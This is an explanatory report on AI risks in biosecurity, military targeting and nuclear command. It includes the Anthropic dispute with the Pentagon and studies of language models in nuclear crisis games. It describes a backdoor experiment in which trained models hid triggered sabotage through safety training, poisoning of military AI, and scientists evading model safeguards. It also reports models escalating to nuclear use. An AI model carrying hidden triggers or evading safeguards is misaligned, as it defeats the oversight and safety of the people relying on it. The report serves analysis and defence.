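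They were also asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk, which fits the idea that other steps limit attackers. But the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which happen for other reasons. If accidents make up much of the 0.3%, the estimated risk of a deliberate attack would have risen by a larger factor.

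These are opinions, and the respondents had just misjudged the trial. They expected only slow improvement, with 7% of people succeeding with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with these newer models, so the 2025 result is better evidence of AI's abilities at the time than of its current ones.

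### Experts and design tools

Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help experts first and that uplift for experts matters more for the worst risks. Someone with years of training is much more likely to succeed at the laboratory step, so help with the first step in the chain produces more successes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that even basic university training may help people ask AI more precise questions and judge its answers. But experts are a much smaller group, and they already know some of what AI could tell them. None of the trials described here measured uplift for experts.

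Anthropic has reported that some trained people tried to get help from its models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including in biology. The scientists in the biological cases had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts but was not sure what the scientists intended. The cases show that some trained researchers were determined to use the models, but not that anyone was building a weapon.

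Biological design tools could do the most damage. In its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, describes a skilled attacker using them to create something far more dangerous than any natural pathogen. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of such tools in 2025. In a presentation of the index, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe called the tools a "different threat surface" from language models. The index's main result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so their makers cannot check who uses them.

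A tool with high potential for misuse may still be unable to design a weapon. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could design simple biological molecules but not a new virus, largely for lack of suitable data. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The Academies' conclusion therefore no longer holds for all viruses, but the work did not show that AI can design viruses that infect people, which the AI's developers had deliberately left out of its training data. An expert would also still have to make and test any design a tool produced.

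### Defences at each step

A defence can target a step that AI hardly affects. In the example with invented numbers, AI raised the first probability from 0.2 to 0.8. If governments and companies made materials harder to obtain, so that the chance of completing the laboratory work fell from 0.1 to 0.025, the overall chance would return to 0.006. This is why roundtable participants were especially interested in measures outside the AI models.

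One such measure is DNA screening. Biologists order DNA from companies that make it, and the price has dropped from about $10 per genetic letter in 2000 to less than 10 cents. Many companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because screening applies to a physical product, it can stop someone whichever AI model they used. But much of it is voluntary, and an attacker may look for a company that doesn't screen. Stephenson warned that AI might also design a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list. Checking customers as well as sequences would help, because an order may be suspicious if the customer has no plausible reason to place it, even when the sequence itself raises no concern.

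AI companies can also manage access by giving verified researchers abilities they withhold from the public, and by watching for suspicious patterns of use. Blocking those abilities for everyone would hinder vaccine research. Ordinary safeguards were weak in 2025, since 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Companies have strengthened their safeguards since then, but managed access cannot cover models with public weights, and nobody can recall those weights once people have copied them.

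If prevention fails, early detection can still save lives by giving health services time to respond, but it is hard to do well. The US government's BioWatch programme samples city air for signs of an attack, and naturally occurring microbes have often set off false alarms, which made officials less willing to trust it. Better detection and stronger public health services would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if AI turns out to add little risk.

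Layers of defence work best when they fail for different reasons. If two defences each stop half of all attempts independently, a quarter get past both. But a skilled attacker who can evade one is more likely to evade the other, so together they may stop a smaller share of attempts by skilled attackers, who matter most.

### One agency for biosecurity

Participants at the roundtable had complained that responsibility for biosecurity was scattered across the government. In June 2026, FAS published *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a briefing paper by Sam Weiss Evans on how to design a single federal agency for biological safety and security. Evans argues that no existing body is mainly responsible for detecting and preventing biological threats to the United States. He says officials wait for something to go wrong, then give the problem to whichever agency is convenient, a habit he calls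 "whoops then fix". Each agency also tends to notice only the dangers that its existing tools can address.

In 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology unanimously recommended bringing the work together. A bill introduced in Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require the White House to identify gaps, look for responsibilities it could combine and write a plan for combining them. That might lead to a new agency, but the bill would not create one itself.

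Evans uses DNA screening as an example of what an agency could achieve. He thinks an agency could have introduced screening within 18 months, instead of the two decades that basic oversight has taken, and tested a no-blame system for reporting suspicious orders within two years. One responsible body would plausibly have acted faster, but his timetable is a guess. Industry resistance or lack of political interest may have caused part of the delay, and a new agency would have faced the same obstacles.

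The National Research Council's criticisms show that combining scattered work in the Department of Homeland Security did not by itself produce sound risk analysis. A merger can also distract staff for years. Congress could limit that danger by requiring screening and funding new uplift trials now, while the White House studies whether a single agency would do the job better.

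## Human control over military AI

The main worry about AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons is that people will misuse it, but an army can cause a disaster while using AI as intended. For example, software might mistake a wedding convoy for enemy troops and an officer might approve the strike. One of FAS's workshop memos, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Integration*, covers this subject. The final report's chapter on vulnerability also focuses on the armed forces, where stakes are high, time is short and opponents try to make systems fail.

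### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a drone that searches an area for enemy radar and dives onto whatever it finds. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets that a person has selected. A decision-support system analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks a commander's options, but does not carry out attacks.

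The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in 2023. The directive says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though senior officials must review some of these weapons before the military develops and fields them.

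Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. If software proposes 50 buildings as targets, an officer approves them, and pilots destroy them with guided bombs, the directive applies to the bombs but not to the software that proposed the targets. The laws of war still apply to the strikes, but nobody has to give the software the scrutiny that a new autonomous weapon would get. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on a mistaken belief that advisory systems leave human judgement intact.

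The gap may not last, because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Extending the directive to all software that handles intelligence would also cover harmless tools, such as programs that translate captured documents. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that regulation should depend on how the AI behaves. Such a rule could cover any system that nominates targets, whether or not it is part of a weapon.

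### What human approval is worth

FAS attributes the danger to three changes that reinforce one another. Officers lose control as they delegate tasks to fast, closely connected systems, which leave little time to step in. Operators have less insight into decisions because they cannot see how a model reached its answer. Armed forces that fear falling behind show less restraint and put quick adoption ahead of careful testing.

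The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before it takes effect. This prevents an error only if the person notices it, and FAS thinks people often won't. One reason is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, which is strongest when people are rushed or overloaded. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because they remember a system's past mistakes or don't understand how it works. Over time, people who rely on software may also lose the skill to do the work themselves, and with it the ability to tell when the software is wrong.

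Automation bias has caused deaths with older systems. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew could have held fire but shot the jet down, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the military had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check each target, but there was no such attack that night.

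Advisory software can produce the same habit. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

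A better model can even let more errors through. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The army then installs a model that is wrong only 3% of the time. The reviewer now rarely sees a mistake, pays less attention and catches 10%. The numbers are invented:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
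|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful reviewer | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Better model, inattentive reviewer | 30 | 3 (10%) | 27 |
| Better model, careful reviewer | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 |

To do as well as before, the reviewer of the better model would have to catch a third of its errors. That may be difficult even for an alert reviewer, because a better model probably stops making obvious mistakes before subtle ones. Workload also matters, since a person who reviews 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each.

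Distrust also causes harm. If the reviewer of the older model rejected a fifth of its 950 correct recommendations, the army would lose 190 pieces of good advice, some of which might be warnings of an attack.

Approval has some value in this example, since even the inattentive reviewer catches three errors. It becomes a problem when commanders treat it as proof of safety and drop other checks or give the system riskier work. The army may still have good reason to use AI. If analysts working alone would have made 80 errors in 1,000 decisions, both versions of the system are an improvement.

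### Who trusts the machine too much?

Michael Horowitz, who took part in the FAS project, and Lauren Kahn studied these tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which FAS cites. They ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

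People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected whether they changed their answers.

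If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short training course could do harm by making people who distrust AI trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also could not assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who knew a lot about it may have differed in other ways, such as education. The experiment is good evidence that both errors occur and vary with experience, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of errors a trained officer would catch in a real operations room.

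An army could measure what share of an AI system's errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the system's recommendations during exercises. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Such a test would fit the advice from FAS's second nuclear roundtable, where participants wanted testers to evaluate the whole team of people and AI, as well as the model. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the reviewers will learn to spot the wrong kind of error.

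### Errors that a reviewer cannot see

Even a careful reviewer needs some information that the software lacks to catch the software's mistakes. If the officer and the software rely on the same doctored satellite image, the officer will probably confirm the mistake. FAS compares military systems to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in safety engineering. Each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Tainted data can cause such an accident by misleading both the model and its reviewer.

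Military AI draws on commercial satellites, public websites, contractors' databases and allies' intelligence. Each source gives an opponent another way in. FAS describes several methods:

- **Poisoning the training data.** An opponent slips misleading examples into the data from which a model learns. The model might then ignore a certain kind of vehicle, and nobody would find out until a war.
- **Deceiving the sensors.** Decoys and false signals can make a working model misread what is in front of it.
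- **Flooding.** An opponent supplies so much worthless information that the system gives real signals a low priority.

Models can also contain hidden back doors. FAS's cybersecurity memo describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained language models to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared, and then to write software with flaws an attacker could exploit. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour and taught the models to hide it better. An army that buys a model trained by a company on data from thousands of sources has little chance of finding such a trigger by ordinary testing.

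An opponent may not need to tamper with an army's data to do harm, because an army that merely suspects its data are tainted may stop trusting accurate intelligence. When something goes wrong, investigators may struggle to work out which of the many sources caused it.

Testing can reveal some weaknesses, but armies have little experience of AI in the situations that matter most. FAS notes that simulations may leave out an enemy who adapts, and that testers who play the enemy are limited by their own imagination. If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, but only in conditions like those of the tests, and an opponent will look for different ones. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, which endangers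 its military effectiveness and its compliance with the laws of war.

FAS also finds that existing testing is fragmented, because different parts of the armed forces use different measures and assumptions. Few people understand both the models and the operations, so the services rely on contractors. Officials may make matters worse by tracking how many AI systems they have fielded and how fast, which rewards them for finishing tests early.

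Even a well-tested system can become unavailable. Armed forces increasingly run AI on commercial cloud services, which depend on data centres, undersea cables and electricity. FAS points to attacks on such infrastructure in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. It is also unclear whether military or civilian customers would get priority if both needed the same computers in a crisis. Armed forces can prepare by keeping people ready to work without AI, but this is harder if those people have lost the skill. Regularly switching the software off in exercises could preserve that skill.

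FAS convincingly explains how these failures could happen but does not estimate how often they do, and much of the relevant evidence is probably classified. Its list of failures is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether a particular system is too dangerous to use.

### The case for adoption

Supporters of military AI say that it can process far more battlefield data than people can and let commanders act before the enemy does. They also expect more accurate targeting and fewer casualties, according to the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks. Autonomy is also useful when an enemy jams communications, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator cannot receive approval.

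Rivals' progress adds to the pressure on the US military to adopt AI. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that competition with China shaped policy under both President Biden and President Trump, although Biden's administration put regulation ahead of adoption. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the US military has used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, 2026). The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, promised in its AI strategy to reward "AI-first" ways of working and eliminate bureaucratic barriers.

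*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight barriers to adoption. Some of them, such as cultural inertia, slow bureaucracy and industrial problems, should be removed. But testing requirements are also on the list, and removing those would speed up adoption while making failures harder to foresee.

Critics reply that the benefits of autonomy appear in the conditions where it is least safe. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomy is valuable when commanders must decide quickly or cannot communicate, but argues that AI is also most fragile in those conditions and operators are most likely to defer to it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points to errors by AI-equipped drones in Ukraine and errors in AI-generated intelligence in Gaza.

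Whether speed is dangerous depends on how commanders use the time they save. If software cuts the analysis of a target from an hour to five minutes, they can spend the other 55 minutes looking for mistakes or approving more strikes. Civilian deaths also depend on that choice, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to predict them. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but the army carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

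The argument that a country must adopt military AI because its rivals will is partly circular, since each country's adoption gives the other a reason to hurry. Promises of restraint could slow this, but they are hard to verify. FAS observes that outsiders can't easily see whether a person really reviews a system's recommendations, whereas an inspector can count missiles. A government that doubts its rival's promise may assume the rival is breaking it and remove its own checks. Still, fielding a system that fails in combat gains a country nothing, so even a government that cares only about winning has reason to test its systems first.

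### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If human approval is an unreliable safeguard, it matters who decides which uses to ban. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who could set limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

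Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and Amodei refused. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

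The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company should not overrule an elected government on lawful military action. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander would need to know which model a tool used before knowing what the tool could be used for. A supplier might also change a model without the army noticing.

Anthropic's refusal also had a sound basis. "Any lawful use" leaves the limits to existing law and to policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, so a contract can ban uses that the law and the directive allow. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. The supply-chain label went further by also stopping other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

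Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised.

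On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent reported for *DefenseScoop* in October 2026 that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision threatens every defence contractor. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He noted that in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

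Meanwhile, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. At the end of August it added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The October date was about seven months after the order to remove Claude, which suggests how long a military might need to replace a model it depends on.

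FAS cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence of the misunderstandings that can arise when one organisation designs a system and another uses it. But the two seem to have understood each other well, and disagreed about who had the authority to decide. More technical staff in government, which FAS recommends, would not have resolved that disagreement.

ARI wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. Such a law would apply to every supplier, whereas a company's limits bind only its own products, and only while the customer needs those products. If the law required only that someone approve each strike, an officer with 20 seconds to look at a screen would satisfy it. To be worth much, the law would have to guarantee the officer enough time, a source of information besides the software, and the authority to refuse. It would also have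 to cover the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

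## AI in nuclear command and in nuclear crises

Human approval is hardest to rely on when a president must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time. Officers have to detect the missile, judge whether the attack is real and reach the president, who may have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before it lands.

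Nuclear weapons depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which in the United States consists of more than 250 separate programmes. These must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them otherwise. The two aims conflict, since an extra lock against unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one.

### From sensor to order

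If Russia launched missiles, American satellites would detect the heat of their engines, and radars would pick them up later in flight. Computers would combine the data, and officers would judge whether the warning was real. Senior commanders would then brief the president on a set of options that planners had prepared beforehand and summarised in a binder known as the Black Book. If the president chose one, staff would send a coded order, called an Emergency Action Message, to the crews who control the weapons. AI could enter at every step:

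| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find launches and troop movements in sensor data | It misses a launch or reports one that didn't happen |
| Assessment | Combine sensor data with intelligence about the rival's forces | A wrong conclusion looks well supported |
| Advice | Look up facts, summarise them, recommend options | It leaves out an option or describes one misleadingly |
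| Decision | Order a launch if the leaders are dead | It starts a war that nobody chose |
| Order | Find a working radio link, or reassign targets when a missile fails | It alters the attack in ways the president didn't intend |

AI could also help with peacetime work such as maintenance and war planning. The United States has long used rule-based software to combine early-warning data, and machine learning already helps its analysts sort satellite images.

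Participants at FAS's first roundtable, in February 2025, saw little risk in AI that predicts when a part will fail, because engineers have real data and time to check the predictions. They worried most about planning, targeting and advice to leaders. They considered early warning a fairly low-stakes use, at least for older kinds of software. This judgment is hard to accept, because a false warning is one of the more likely causes of an accidental nuclear war.

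Some of them expected national leaders, who tend to be old, to distrust AI, while others said leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do. A survey like the one by the Institute for Security and Technology and FLI could show how common each view is among practitioners, but not what a president would do in a crisis.

A year later, at the second nuclear roundtable, participants argued for judging each use of AI separately rather than being for or against AI as a whole. They doubted that anyone was yet equipped to do so, because officials don't know the models well enough to write precise rules and developers don't know how nuclear forces operate. In its memo on the meeting, FAS also warned of "function creep", in which a tool gradually takes on riskier work. For example, staff who use a program to summarise maintenance reports might start using it to summarise intelligence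 for the president. FAS wants new tests and fresh authorisation before any such change.

### What the president sees

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had said in some form that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Such a promise rules out letting AI make the decision, but does not rule out using it for detection, assessment and advice. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that the consensus on launch decisions overshadows a less understood danger, that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

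Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, asked, "What if POTUS is being informed only by screens driven by GPT?" Lin (2025) implied in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* that a person would still make the decision in that case, but it would be unclear how much of it was really that person's own.

Some American promises of human control cover more than the launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that a person would be in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, Vox reported. "Informing" extends the promise to the information the president receives, but an officer who reads an AI-written summary aloud to the president is arguably in the loop too. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describes other officials who set a less strict standard and want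 people "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop can interrupt a system, but the system doesn't have to wait for approval.

Small choices about presentation can also affect the decision. In a background paper for the first roundtable, Jon Wolfsthal imagined two ways to report the same event. The president could see a green box with a message that a missile is being fuelled, or a flashing red box with a message that it is being prepared for launch. The red box is more alarming and adds a guess about the rival's intentions. The president might never learn that the guess came from software.

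*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

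The researchers later showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%. About 35% favoured the smaller strike, slightly more than when it had been the only nuclear option. An AI system that drew up the president's options could therefore make a nuclear strike more likely by including a worse one alongside it, without stating anything false. The experiment didn't involve AI, and its participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome. Human advisers can also slant a list of options, but Congress can question them afterwards.

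False information can spread far through a military even when people remain in charge. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) quotes unnamed sources who said that the report was false and that its writers had used AI. The military had already begun planning a response. A warning of incoming missiles would leave much less time to find such a mistake.

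### Why most alarms would be false

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. He had noticed that the system showed only a handful of missiles, whereas a real first strike would probably involve hundreds.

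The rarity of real attacks is another reason to doubt an alarm. Suppose a warning system makes 10 million assessments, and only one involves a real attack. The system detects that attack, but it also raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 other assessments, or about 100 times in total. Its assessments are right 99.999% of the time, yet only about 1% of its alarms are real.

These invented figures can also be used to compare improvements:

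| Warning system | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| One detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Two detectors that must agree and fail independently | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Two detectors that must agree, but 1% of false alarms fool both | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Adding a second detector helps far more than improving the first, provided the two fail for different reasons. This is why the United States uses both infrared satellites and radar. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, a single mistake could make the satellites and radar appear to confirm each other.

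The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis made a real attack 100 times more likely, an alarm from the single detector would be real about half the time. Leaders can reasonably take a warning more seriously during a crisis, but a false warning is also more dangerous then.

Nobody can measure these rates with much confidence. Testers would need about 300,000 assessments without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, and they would have to collect nearly all of them in peacetime. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely for nuclear decisions.

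### Other routes to escalation

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or escalate in a crisis. It depends largely on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. AI could weaken stability even if every warning system worked perfectly.

One danger is that AI could speed up a nuclear crisis. A panellist at the second nuclear roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk and governments time to reconsider. If AI lets one side plan an attack in minutes, its rival may feel it has to decide just as fast. Aguirre warned in a background paper for the first roundtable that a faster crisis would also make automation bias worse.

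Countries may also misjudge each other's AI. Participants at the first roundtable feared that a government would assume the worst about a rival, for instance that the rival had connected its early-warning system directly to its missiles. The government might then mistake a routine software test for preparation for war. Experts on China told the meeting that Beijing and Washington each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI that could harm them.

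Such fears have some historical basis. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimetr, which would allow a launch without further action from leaders once they had activated it and certain conditions were met. In a background paper for the second roundtable, Austin Long explained that the system appealed to the Soviet leadership because it had no clear line of succession and didn't trust its generals with the authority to launch. A modern ruler in that position might want an AI imitation of himself to take over if he were killed. This could help deter a deliberate attack, because killing the ruler would no longer prevent retaliation, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

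AI that finds hidden weapons could be destabilising even if it isn't part of NC3. Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks, and nuclear powers hide others on submarines. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers. If its enemy can find and destroy 60, it still has 40 with which to retaliate. If AI lets the enemy destroy 95, only five survive, and missile defences might stop some of their missiles. The country might respond by building more missiles or by planning to launch them at the first warning of an attack. It might do so even if the enemy's AI didn't work, as long as it believed the AI did. Some experts at the first roundtable thought China was building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it worried that its forces might not survive an attack. AI could also help China track the systems searching for its launchers and hide the launchers from them.

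A promise to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons does not address this problem. Wolfsthal found it hard to imagine a president asking the navy to stop getting better at finding enemy submarines.

Disinformation can endanger a country by affecting the public as well as the government. A faked video of a leader announcing an attack could cause panic and make it harder for the real leader to back down. Accurate information can also mislead, as in an exercise imagined by Slovic and Lin in which AI correctly detects that mobile launchers are moving. A worried official may see preparation for an attack, although the rival could just be trying to protect its missiles.

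### The case for using AI

Long, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, thinks AI would probably add only modestly to the danger of false alarms, since American warning systems are already highly automated. AI might even reduce that danger by quickly checking alarms against other intelligence. If satellites indicated a Russian attack while Russia's submarines were in port and its bombers were unarmed, the alarm would be less believable. The other intelligence would work like the second detector in the table, as long as it and the satellite data didn't share errors.

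AI might also help planners avoid mistakes like the one in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It could find new ways to send orders after an attack had damaged communications. A president confident of being able to retaliate later would have less reason to hurry.

Faster assessment should also give the president more time to think. Participants at the first roundtable disagreed about whether this would happen, because quick analysis might create an expectation of quick decisions. They also noted other ways to gain time. For example, a president could resolve never to retaliate until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack. The United States might lose missiles in their silos, but its submarines at sea would probably survive. This policy could gain more time than any software, but only while the submarines remained hard to find.

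FAS recommended comparing AI with alternatives of this kind before adopting it. This is sensible advice, and there is still time to follow it. Participants said much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and the government is replacing most of its nuclear forces anyway, at a cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

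Long was more cautious about advice to the president. He described a series of small steps: putting the Black Book on a tablet, adding links to databases, adding software that works out what the president wants to know, and finally adding software that recommends a course of action. He thought each step probably added risk, even though it might seem reasonable.

### Language models in crisis games

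Researchers have begun to test what language models would recommend in a nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports on 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models in each game assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until it had made its own.

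The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which included threats and alerts. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently when time is short.

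Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. The levels are cumulative, so a model that went straight to threatening strategic strikes would count as having reached tactical use. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but these signals included alerts and posturing.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis and only happened once it had reached the nuclear level. The objection is fair about all-out war, since Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately, but it doesn't explain why no model chose to make a concession.

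The design of the games probably encouraged escalation in other ways. Some scenarios included a warning that a country would lose its allies if it backed down, and every game ended with a winner. The models may have been playing to win a game in which no real people would die. Because only AI systems played, the results cannot show whether people would have been more restrained.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with many more answers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening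 or using conventional or nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

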